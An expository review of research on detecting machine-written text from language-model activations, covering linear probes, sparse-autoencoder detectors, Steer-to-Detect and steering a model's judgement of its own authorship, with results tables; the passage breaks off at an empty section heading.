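The activations of a model that only reads a text can also show whether a machine wrote it. The reading model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text, and it stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. It processes the text as if it were about to continue it. To predict the next word well, it needs information about many properties of the text so far, such as subject, tense and formality, so its activations carry that information. If human and machine texts differ in these properties, the activations will differ too. A machine-text direction is a direction along which the activations differ.

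In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared a model's activations with perplexity as ways to separate human and machine text. They had four models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then fed each model its own summaries and the BBC's. They averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens of each summary and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the summaries. The table shows AUROC for three of the models. "Prompt" means the model also read the request and the article.

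| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Without the prompt, perplexity distinguished human from machine summaries at close to chance for the Llama models and worse than chance for Ministral. This is another case of the capybara problem, since a summary is easy to predict from its article but not on its own. The activations separated the summaries almost perfectly with or without the prompt.

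The comparison favours the activations because the classifier was trained on labelled summaries of the same kind, while the perplexity score used no labelled examples. The BBC's summaries probably also share a house style, which the classifier could have learned instead of anything general about human writing. Although the paper calls the ability self-recognition, this test included no summaries by other models, so the classifier may have detected machine text in general.

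### SV-Detect

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, built a detector that uses every layer. In the main version, a frozen GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters reads the text. At each layer $l$, the program averages the activations over all $T$ tokens:

$$a_l(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t}$$

During training, a logistic regression learns to tell the averages for human texts from those for machine texts. Its weights, rescaled to length 1, become the direction $v_l$ for that layer. For a new text, the program computes the cosine similarity between the average activation and the direction:

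$$s_l(x) = \frac{a_l(x) \cdot v_l}{\lVert a_l(x) \rVert}$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the average activation and the direction, so it doesn't depend on the length of either vector. With a direction of (1, 0), average activations of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both score 0.6. A second logistic regression then combines the scores from all the layers into a probability that a machine wrote the text.

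Vishnyakov and Gaintseva call these directions steering vectors because researchers build steering vectors in the same ways. But they used the directions only to analyze finished texts and never added them to a model's activations during generation. Their results show how well the directions detect machine text, but not how steering with them would change a model's text.

#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar text

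DetectRL, one of the two main benchmarks, covers four kinds of writing, four source models and several ways of disguising machine text. When the training and test texts came from the same part of DetectRL, SV-Detect had an AUROC of at least 0.998 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder had at least 0.983. These tests are therefore too easy to show much difference between good detectors.

Human and machine text are harder to separate when the directions are trained on one kind of writing and tested on another. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tried three ways of building the directions on all 12 such pairings of scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews. The averages below come from their published results.

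| How they built the directions | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Difference of means | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Main axis of variation | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The difference of means was a worse detector than logistic regression because it ignores how much individual texts vary along each direction. Logistic regression can give less weight to directions where this variation is large compared with the average difference between human and machine text. Replacing GPT-Neo with a small Qwen 3 base model as the reading model raised the lowest AUROC from 0.82 to 0.94.

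*RepreGuard* (2025), an earlier activation-based detector, uses the main axis of variation, and its results depend much more on the reading model than SV-Detect's do. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained both detectors on RAID and tested them at a 5% false-positive rate. *RepreGuard* found 93% of the machine texts with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader but only 5% with GPT-Neo, while SV-Detect found 99.7% with either.

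The other main benchmark, MIRAGE, includes human texts that a model has polished or rewritten. SV-Detect was trained on 500 human texts and GPT-3.5-polished versions of them. Its AUROC was 0.98 for fully generated text and about 0.91 for both polished and rewritten text. Fast-DetectGPT scored about 0.77 on generated text, 0.57 on polished text and 0.55 on rewritten text. DetectAnyLLM, a trained detector designed for such edits, did slightly better than SV-Detect on polished and rewritten text, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93.

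A detector trained on MIRAGE reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on DetectRL, compared with 0.87 for a large RoBERTa trained on the same 500 pairs. When both were trained on DetectRL and tested on MIRAGE, RoBERTa scored slightly higher, at 0.92 against 0.89.

Transfer to RAID was much weaker. At a false-positive rate of 5%, SV-Detect trained on MIRAGE found 71% of the texts from chat models but only 10% of those from base models. When trained on DetectRL, it found 65% and 27%. Binoculars, which needs no training, found 87% and 59%. After training on RAID, SV-Detect found nearly all the base-model text, so GPT-Neo's activations do contain information that identifies such text. But SV-Detect mostly missed it when using directions learned from chat models. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that detectors largely respond to traces of instruction tuning. A machine-text direction may therefore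 be closer to a "chat assistant" direction, depending on the texts used to build it.

### Surface cues and deeper signal

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested whether the directions capture more than features people can count, because if they didn't, there would be little reason to look inside a model. They used a classifier whose only inputs were the length of the text and counts of em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold text, headings, connectives such as "Moreover", casual words such as "kinda", formal words such as "utilizing", and obvious leftovers such as an "[Assistant]:" label.

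| Texts | Counted features (AUROC) | SV-Detect (AUROC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 0.76–0.82 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.13–0.24 |
| DetectRL | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09–0.12 |

Simple counts already separate human and machine text fairly well, and using activations improves the separation considerably. The MIRAGE figures for SV-Detect come from a stronger version than the one described above, with three directions per layer and 300 more training pairs. With the standard version, the difference on MIRAGE would be about 0.09 to 0.22.

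The difference shows what this particular list of counts missed. Some of that information could still be stylistic, because a longer list might have captured it. Baidya and colleagues' list of over 60 features, for example, worked almost perfectly on familiar text, although on a different dataset.

The words associated with each direction suggest what else might have belonged on the list. For each of four reading models, the researchers passed the direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, as if it were an ordinary activation, and looked at which tokens got the highest and lowest logits. "Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared on the machine side for all four models, while words such as "anyway", "basically" and "really" were common on the human side. The models come from three families, so the contrast between polished and casual language isn't specific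 to GPT-Neo.

The directions probably also picked up British and American spelling. The human side included "programme", "analysed", "organise" and "licences", while the machine side included "color", "behaviors" and "favorable", and part of the human text in DetectRL comes from BBC news articles. Spelling wasn't among the counted features, so some of the apparently deeper signal may be this surface cue. A detector that relied on spelling would wrongly flag more American writers than British ones.

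### A shared direction

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, tested whether one direction is enough to separate human and machine text. A linear classifier measures how far an activation lies along a single direction, so its boundary is flat. The researchers trained neural networks of increasing complexity, which can learn curved boundaries, on activations from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. AUROC fell as complexity rose, on both familiar and unfamiliar texts. A curved boundary evidently didn't help, but this doesn't prove that the true boundary is flat, because complex classifiers also need more examples to learn well.

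The detector reads the activation at the last token, where attention can combine information from the whole text. At each layer, it reduces the activation's 4,096 numbers to positions along the 100 main axes of variation, and logistic regression then finds a direction in that smaller space. The final score is the text's position along these directions, averaged over all layers.

The researchers compared this detector with 16 others on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has four parts, which differ in the property shown in the table. "Same" means the training and test texts came from the same part, and "new" means they came from different parts. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the published results for each benchmark.

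| Benchmark | Parts differ in | RoBERTa, same | Linear, same | RoBERTa, new | Linear, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | kind of writing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MultiSocial | language | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| RAID | source model | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| TSM | writing task | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The linear detector's advantage was largest on hard tasks. On TSM, which covers Wikipedia editing tasks such as extending a human paragraph or changing its style, Binoculars had an average AUROC of only 0.56. American spelling can't be the whole explanation. A detector trained on, say, German posts can't learn about it, yet these detectors still worked on Russian and Chinese.

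The linear detector came close to its best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled texts, while RoBERTa improved more slowly and varied more between random samples. In that test, the researchers found the 100 axes using the full training set, which someone with only 10 texts wouldn't have, but the result was nearly the same when they skipped that step and used all 4,096 numbers. The detector also worked on short texts, with an AUROC of 0.97 on scientific abstracts cut to 125 characters, about 20 words.

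A likely reason so few examples are enough is that different datasets lead to similar directions. Quaremba and colleagues compared the directions learned from all 16 parts at layer 16. Cosine similarity was high within each benchmark and moderate between benchmarks, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. They note in their limitations section that this does not establish a universal direction. The similarity could equally come from a confound the datasets share instead of a real difference between human and machine text, and SV-Detect's poor transfer to base models suggests that at least some of these directions don't apply to all machine text.

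#### Degrees of editing

Quaremba and colleagues also tested whether a direction learned from purely human and purely machine texts could measure how much a model had edited a human text. They scored texts that models had polished to different degrees and compared the scores with three measures of how far each text differed from its original. The scores correlated strongly with all three, although the training labels had only two values.

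In a further test, the linear detector and RoBERTa sorted 200 texts into human, edited and fully machine-written, using two thresholds chosen on separate texts. The linear detector was right 85% of the time and RoBERTa 65%. In most of its mistakes, the linear detector confused human text with edited text.

These results suggest that the direction works as a scale, but not necessarily that the reading model has a concept of how machine-like a text is. A more heavily edited text contains more words and phrases chosen by a machine, so a score that responded to those phrases would also rise with the amount of editing.

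#### How widely the activations are spread

Human and machine activations also differ in how widely they spread. Quaremba and colleagues measured this for sets of texts in several ways. Anisotropy is the share of the total variation that lies along the single most important axis:

$$A = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the amount of spread along axis $i$ and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Effective rank is roughly the number of axes that matter:

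$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A set of activations with spreads of 2, 2 and 2 along three axes has an anisotropy of 0.33 and an effective rank of 3. A set with spreads of 4, 1 and 1 has an anisotropy of 0.89 and an effective rank of 2.4, because most of its variation is along one axis. In Llama's middle and later layers, machine texts had higher anisotropy and lower effective rank than human texts. They also had lower entropy, a related measure of spread, and lower intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's position among its neighbours.

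The pattern held across several benchmarks, though it was less clear where the texts came from several models or included attempts to disguise them. This could be because human texts come from many writers with different habits, while machine texts come from only a few models. If so, the pattern partly reflects how researchers assemble such datasets.

The narrower spread of machine texts can't by itself explain why a linear classifier works, although the paper offers it as a plausible explanation. If machine texts had positions between −1 and 1 on some axis and human texts had positions between −3 and 3, no single threshold would separate them. A linear classifier needs the two groups to be in different places, and these measures don't show where the groups are.

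### A detector with readable features

SV-Detect and the detector by Quaremba and colleagues give a score but no reasons that an accused writer could check. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single direction with many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, each with a short description.

Their detector runs the text through Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs at four layers convert the model's activations into 16,384 features per layer. The detector records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. A Gemini model generated a description of each feature from passages that activated it to different degrees, then used only that description to predict how strongly other passages would activate the feature. In the main version, the researchers kept a feature only if the rank correlation between the predicted and real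 levels was above 0.7. A logistic regression combines the remaining features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On general text, about 40 to 110 features contribute to the score of an average document, few enough for a person to read through.

#### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

The researchers built three versions. The first uses existing SAEs for the ordinary Gemma model, the second trains those SAEs further on text from the detection dataset, and the third fine-tunes Gemma as a detector before training the SAEs on its activations. The researchers trained all three on COLING, a collection with text from 41 language models. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on counts of more than 930 features of style and grammar. The first three columns of numbers show AUROC, and the last shows the share of machine texts in the COLING test set that were detected at a 5% false-positive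 rate.

| Detector | COLING, familiar text | COLING, test set | RAID | Found in COLING test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAEs | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 | 53% |
| Existing SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 61% |
| SAEs with further training | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 89% |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 | 49% |

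Fine-tuning the whole model gave the best results on familiar text, but on the COLING test set it did worse than using the ordinary model's features. Fine-tuning probably taught Gemma patterns specific to the training data, and the SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model then picked up the same patterns. The ordinary model was never trained to detect machine text, so the information in its features must come from its general training on text. SV-Detect, which used Llama 2 7B to read the text, had a similar AUROC of 0.938 on the same test set.

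The texts are only relatively unfamiliar, because COLING and RAID both contain material from ArXiv and Wikipedia. Dugan and colleagues warn that results on these datasets may not represent performance on truly new kinds of text.

#### Typical features

The researchers also trained detectors on academic peer reviews. The table shows some of the most influential features and how many human and machine reviews each was active in.

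| Description of the feature | Points towards | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | machine | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| The word "potential" | machine | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Double colon after a bold heading | machine | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | human | 42,744 | 755 |

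Most of these features are very specific surface cues. Several of the strongest machine features are formatting habits, while the human features have more to do with a reviewer's voice. Every trained detector, including the one that used counted features, had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 on these reviews. The dataset evidently contains cues that make the task too easy, and the readable features show what they are.

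In the COLING detectors, one of the strongest features responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model". The version that used existing SAEs relied heavily on features for HTML code and software licences, which indicate where a text came from rather than who wrote it. An auditor can find and remove such a feature. It's less clear what to do about the double colons, which are real evidence if a model reliably produces them, but only until its formatting changes.

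#### Removing one feature at a time

A readable description of a feature is useful only if it correctly identifies what affects the score. To test the descriptions, Dugan and colleagues took 500 human and 500 machine texts from each dataset and calculated how much the score would change if they set one feature to zero. They then asked Gemini to paraphrase the text to remove only that feature, based on its description, and measured how much the score actually changed.

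Across features, the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING, depending on the detector version and whether it used only well-described features. For peer reviews, 89% to 99% of features changed in the predicted direction. The test worked less well on COLING partly because many of the common features there respond to full stops and sentence boundaries, which a paraphrase can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

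A rank correlation shows that features with larger predicted effects tended to have larger real effects, but it does not show whether the sizes matched. In one peer-review detector, the average predicted change for a feature that responds to commas was 0.16 log-odds, and the real change was 0.18. For a feature that responds to "is" and "are", the predicted change was 0.03 and the real change was 0.54. Rewording a sentence to avoid "is" changes much else in the sentence, so other features changed too.

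The descriptions can also be too broad. A feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if the example passages contain "Tom" only in that position, Gemini will describe it as a feature for "Tom". In an informal check, about half the descriptions were almost exactly right, and the other half had this problem to varying degrees.

### Correlation and cause

The paraphrase test shows that changing certain words changes the detector's score, but not that the same features make a model write those words. The directions in SV-Detect and in Quaremba and colleagues' detector have the same limitation, because they come from correlations in finished texts.

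A direction can separate two groups perfectly and still work badly for steering. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for machine texts and 0 for human ones, plus an amount $t$ that depends on the topic. The second is just $t$. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly 1 for every machine text and 0 for every human one, so a classifier would learn the direction (1, −1). But if both groups cover the same topics, their average activations differ by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation of a human text would change it from $(t, t)$ to $(t+1, t-1)$. The second number would then correspond to a different topic, and the difference between the two numbers would be 2, which no real text has.

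This could help explain why logistic regression detected machine text better than the difference of means in SV-Detect, whereas the weights of linear classifiers were worse for steering in AxBench. The best choice of token also differs between detection and steering. When Quaremba and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with the average over all tokens, detection AUROC on the Wikipedia tasks fell by 0.02 to 0.16. When Wang and colleagues steered for complexity using the last token instead of the average, they lost nearly all control over it.

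Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, tested for a causal effect by changing the values that a detector receives. Their detector is a linear classifier that uses 9,216 activation values from BERT, an older encoder. For each source model, they selected the values that carried most of the information, fewer than 100 in all. They copied these values from a machine text into the activations for a human text of the same kind, leaving the rest unchanged. This changed the classifier's label to "machine" for 1% to 8% of the human texts, at least ten times as often as copying the same number of randomly chosen values did.

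The selected values affect the classifier's output but rarely determine it. Replacing them with their averages hardly reduced accuracy, because the other values contain much of the same information. The experiment changed only the classifier's input, so it shows what the classifier depends on, but not how BERT processes text or what makes a model's writing recognisable.

To test whether a machine-text direction affects writing, researchers have to add it to a model's activations during generation and examine the resulting text. Kuznetsov and colleagues did this with SAE features. Steering a detector's activations is a different experiment, because it can change the detector's classification of a text without changing the text.

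## Steering the model that reads the text

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) aims to make human and machine texts easier to tell apart by steering the model that reads them. A study of self-recognition uses similar steering to change a model's answer about whether it wrote a text.

### How Steer-to-Detect works

The method runs a text $x$ through a frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, and adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at every token in layer 11. It then averages the activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, and rescales the average to length 1. The resulting vector is $f_v(x)$.

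Training uses labelled texts to learn $v$ along with a typical direction for each class, $\mu_H$ for human and $\mu_M$ for machine. The estimated probability that a machine wrote text $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mu_M \cdot f_v(x)}}{e^{\beta\, \mu_H \cdot f_v(x)} + e^{\beta\, \mu_M \cdot f_v(x)}}$$

where β is a constant, set to 2.5. If $f_v(x)$ has a dot product of 0.9 with $\mu_M$ and 0.5 with $\mu_H$, the probability is 0.73. Training starts with $v = 0$ and repeatedly adjusts $v$ to make the correct labels more probable. After each adjustment, it moves $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ towards the average of the latest texts in their class.

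Adding the same $v$ to every text's activations can separate human from machine texts because the later layers are not linear. If they were, all the texts would move by the same amount and the gap between them wouldn't change. Suppose a later layer subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with 0. Inputs of 0.2 from a human text and 0.8 from a machine text both produce 0. Adding 0.5 to both inputs gives 0.7 and 1.3, and the outputs are now 0 and 0.3.

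### The test and its guarantees

The detection score is

$$S(x) = (\mu_M - \mu_H) \cdot f_v(x)$$

and the detector labels a text as machine-written if its score is above a threshold. Liang and Li assume that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is similar to a bell curve but on the surface of a sphere, and that both classes are equally spread out. Under that assumption, no other test based on $f_v(x)$ finds more machine texts at the same false-positive rate. They set the threshold for a target false-positive rate using a separate set of $n$ human texts.

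The first guarantee covers false positives. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true false-positive rate differs from the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

For 1,000 human texts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, so with a target of 1% the true rate could be as high as 5.4%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 75,000 texts. In practice, the detector did much better than the guarantee requires, with measured rates between 0.8% and 1.3% on four test sets for a target of 1%.

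This guarantee doesn't need the von Mises–Fisher assumption, but it assumes that the $n$ human texts are independent samples from the same population as the human texts the detector will later classify. If the threshold was set on news articles, the guarantee doesn't cover student essays. Liang and Li derive a second bound for a changed population, but it depends on the size of the change, which a user usually doesn't know.

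The guarantee about missed machine texts is weaker. It relies on the von Mises–Fisher assumption and several training conditions, and it only compares the detector with an ideal test that uses the same $v$. If $v$ separates the classes badly, the guarantee still holds even though both the detector and the ideal test miss many machine texts.

### Accuracy, and how much of it comes from steering

Liang and Li trained the detector on 512 pairs of texts from DetectRL, using one source model at a time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected at least 98% of the texts from the model it was trained on and 83% to 100% of those from the other three models. The 83% came from training on GPT-3.5 texts and testing on Claude Instant texts, of which Binoculars detected 38%.

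Texts from newer models and edited texts were harder to detect. A detector trained on texts from GPT-5.4 found 81% of that model's texts, while detectors trained on texts from three other recent models found 57% to 70% of them. The detector's success rate was 24% on polished versions of the DetectRL texts, compared with 97% on the originals.

How well the texts separated also depended heavily on which model read them. On the same DetectRL source texts, the average AUROC was above 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Falcon 7B, but 0.77 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 with Mistral 7B.

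To show that steering helps, Liang and Li removed $v$ and estimated the two class directions from the ordinary activations. A detector trained this way on GPT-3.5 text gave human and machine scores that overlapped by 14% for Claude Instant and 18% for PaLM, and steering separated them much more clearly. But the version without steering is a weak baseline because it relies on the difference between class averages, which Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found to be a worse detector than logistic regression.

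Liang and Li also trained standard classifiers on the same reader's unsteered activations, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows results for human documents that a language model had revised to varying degrees, with training texts from a different model. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of revised texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Sentences revised | Logistic regression, unsteered | Neural network, unsteered | Steer-to-Detect |
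|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 0.87, 34% | 0.88, 37% | 0.90, 38% |
| About 75% | 0.96, 71% | 0.95, 70% | 0.96, 71% |
| 100% | 0.96, 79% | 0.96, 77% | 0.97, 81% |

Steering helped by a few points at most. The unsteered activations evidently already contained most of the useful information, and steering mainly let a very simple test detect it.

### What the learned vector does

Liang and Li tried to interpret a vector learned with Llama 3 8B, using 512 new pairs of texts. They first looked for the tokens whose output vectors have the highest cosine similarity to $v$. These were mostly fragments of words from several languages, and the highest similarity was only 0.074.

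They then measured how steering changed the model's output logits. The tokens whose changes differed most between machine and human texts included "subsequently", "aforementioned", "plethora" and "concurrently", which suggests a connection with formal writing. The nearest-token reading didn't predict these changes. The rank correlation between a token's similarity to $v$ and its average change in logit was 0.061. The correlation between similarity to $v$ and the difference in change between machine and human texts was −0.035, and the two corresponding lists of 50 top tokens had none in common.

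Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found readable words from directions that describe how human and machine activations differ. Training optimized $v$ for its effect after many more layers of processing, so there is less reason to expect its direction to match particular words.

Steering lowered the detection score of human texts by an average of 1.671 and raised that of machine texts by 0.388, which widened the gap by 2.059. About four-fifths of the widening came from the human texts, so $v$ doesn't simply make the model score every text as more machine-written.

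The widening probably overstates the benefit of steering. Liang and Li measured it along $\mu_M - \mu_H$, a direction fitted to steered activations. Unsteered activations can separate well along a different direction, as the results for logistic regression show.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether the model could recognise its own writing when asked. They had it summarise articles or continue existing texts, then tested it in two ways. In the paired test, it was given its own text and someone else's and had to choose its own. In the individual test, it was given one text and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it had written it.

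In the paired test, the model at first scored misleadingly well because its own texts were often longer than the others and it used length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but mostly not from other chat models' writing.

For the individual test, they counted how often the probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after the human text. Random guessing would give 50%.

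| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Tasks based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every set except the Wikipedia tasks. It didn't seem to rely on perplexity, although doing so would have worked well in some cases. Its continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, but perplexity barely correlated with its choices.

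Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style during assistant training, which the base model never had. It may instead have learned what assistants in general sound like, which would explain why it had trouble with other chat models' texts once the texts were equal in length. The base model's failure is also hard to interpret because it was not trained to answer such questions.

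### Steering the answer

The researchers computed a self-recognition vector from 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, where the model had identified both correctly. They averaged the model's activations just before it answered, and took the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text. They also removed any overlap with the directions for answering "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or "I" or "he".

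They then added the vector while the model was producing its answer. At layers 14 to 16, with strengths of about 3 to 6, the model always claimed to have written the text, whoever the real author was. Subtracting the vector made it always deny having written the text. In one example, the unsteered model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

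A vector that made the model more likely to agree with anything could produce the same result, so the researchers also tested theirs on an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on that task, although subtracting it had a modest effect at high strengths. Removing the vector's direction from the activations at layer 16 reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally uses this direction when it answers.

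Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cognitive Surgery* that steering in this way controls the model's answer without making it more accurate. If the model wrote half of the texts and says it wrote all of them, it is right 50% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues instead identify the author from the model's last-layer activations, then edit those activations to produce the matching answer. When Qwen 3 8B had to distinguish its own texts from human ones, this raised its accuracy from 46% to 99.5%. The gain comes from a separate classification step, so it doesn't mean that the model became better at judging authorship, but it does show that a reader's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. The results for BBC summaries suggest the same. Llama 3 scored only 61% when asked, whereas Ardoin and colleagues used activations to separate human summaries from Llama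 3.1's almost perfectly.

### Steering the reading

In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at every layer to every token of the text the model was judging, but not to its answer. They call this "coloring" the text. It made the model more likely to claim it had written the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely.

Coloring also worked in the paired test, where applying it to one of the texts changed which one the model chose. The model answers "1" or "2" in this test, so a vector that only made the model more likely to say "I wrote it" wouldn't favour either answer. The result is good evidence that the vector affects how the model represents what it reads.

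But the model doesn't depend heavily on this vector while reading. When the researchers removed it from the texts' tokens, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no consistent effect.

The name "self-recognition vector" may also be too specific. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and supportive, such as advice about regaining control of one's life. The texts that activated it least were unpleasant or technical, including angry forum replies and a passage about computing infrastructure. Coloring a text could therefore make it look to the model more like an assistant's writing in general.

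### Why steering a reader is different from steering a writer

When a steered model generates text, its altered predictions become part of its later input, which is how repetition can build up. This can't happen when the model only reads a text, because the words are already fixed. Liang and Li added their vector at every token of texts up to 4,096 tokens long and found no sign of collapse. AUROC rose from 0.91 at 256 tokens to 0.9999 at 4,096.

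Let $A(w, r)$ be the AUROC when vector $w$ steers the writer and vector $r$ steers the reader that acts as the detector, with the same human texts throughout. The effect of steering on the detectability of a model's writing is

$$A(w, 0) - A(0, 0)$$

whereas Steer-to-Detect changes the reader:

$$A(0, r) - A(0, 0)$$

The second difference can be large even if the first is zero. Neither steering the model that reads a text nor coloring the text affects the scores of a separate detector such as Binoculars.

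Steer-to-Detect trained its vector $v$ to separate texts inside a reader, and that training doesn't determine what a model would write with $v$ added. Ackerman and Panickssery used their vector in some open-ended writing, with odd results. When asked for an example of an AI assistant, the model steered towards "self" described one called Samantha, "designed to assist me (a human)". The researchers didn't run a detector on this writing.

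In their main experiment, Ardoin and colleagues steered the model that wrote the text. They added a random vector, with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, while the model wrote, then gave the finished text to an unsteered copy. With two possible vectors, comparing the copy's activations with each one identified the right vector for 84.6% of texts, and a trained classifier reached 99.1%. The words must therefore have carried a trace of the steering. But this test compares two steered versions of one model, and the trained classifier fell to about chance on text from a different model family. A trace can also identify the steering vector without making the text look more or less human to a general detector.

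## Whether steering changes detectability or only style

A direct test of whether steering changes detectability would use detectors built without knowledge of the steering vector to score a model's answers to the same prompts with and without steering. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no such test, so the available evidence is indirect. The closest experiments either use detectors trained to find the steering itself, or steer a model along features that predict machine text but don't run a detector on the output.

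### Detecting the steering itself

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steering could work as a watermark, a hidden mark that later identifies a model's text. Pletenev steered models from two families towards formality, sentiment or complexity, or in a random direction. A classifier then looked for the mark in a model's activations as the model read the finished text. Pletenev compared this method with KGW, a standard watermark that makes a secret, changing set of tokens slightly more likely.

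At settings that kept perplexity within 1.15 times the original, the KGW watermark was easier to detect after paraphrasing than the best steering direction. When a tool paraphrased the text sentence by sentence, KGW had an AUROC of 0.81 and the steering direction had 0.65. When the tool paraphrased by paragraph, KGW had 0.65 and the steering direction had 0.59.

Steering in the random direction was as detectable as steering in the meaningful ones, so a classifier that recognises text steered towards formality is probably responding to a general disturbance of the model and not to the formality. Pletenev also found that this disturbance was strongly detectable only when the text had degraded. Similarly, if an ordinary AI-text detector's scores changed after steering towards formality, the formal style might not be the cause.

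Ardoin and colleagues reported better results for steering as a watermark. They told two steered versions of a model apart, and also tested whether a classifier could separate steered text from human text. When they paraphrased only the machine texts, the classifier held up better than the KGW watermark. When they paraphrased the human texts as well, the classifier's accuracy fell, while KGW's hardly changed. The classifier had evidently learned to recognise machine wording in general, and the paraphrasing tool had added some of that wording to the human texts.

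This test also had no unsteered texts, so it can't show whether steering made the model's writing easier to distinguish from human writing. Much of the accuracy might have been possible without steering, since the same researchers could separate unsteered summaries from human ones almost perfectly.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to report when someone is steering them. The best result was 95.5% detection for concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. But these models had access to their own altered activations, which are not available to someone who has only the finished text.

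### Steering along features that predict machine text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) came closer to connecting steering with detectability. They found SAE features that identify machine text, then steered a model along some of them to see how its writing changed.

#### Finding the features

The researchers ran texts from the COLING collection through Gemma 2 2B and used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with about 16,000 features each, at every second layer. For each text, they added up each feature's activity over all the tokens. They then trained a classifier, built from many decision trees, to separate human from machine texts using these totals. It worked best at layer 16, where it outperformed the strongest earlier detector on this dataset. The classifier relied mostly on 1% to 2% of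 the features.

Some features were good detectors on their own. The table shows the results of a rule that calls a text machine-written if the feature is active anywhere in it. The figures are F1 scores, which combine missed texts and false alarms, averaged over the human and machine classes. A perfect score is 1.

| Property linked to the feature | Medicine | Reddit | WikiHow | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
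| Complex sentences | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Assertive claims | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Long introductions | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A feature linked to repeating the same ideas identified text from GPT-3.5 and later GPT models almost perfectly. Formality was another strong indicator. But the features for complexity and assertiveness did worse than chance on older models such as Flan and T0, so they describe how certain generations of models write rather than machine text in general.

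#### Steering with them

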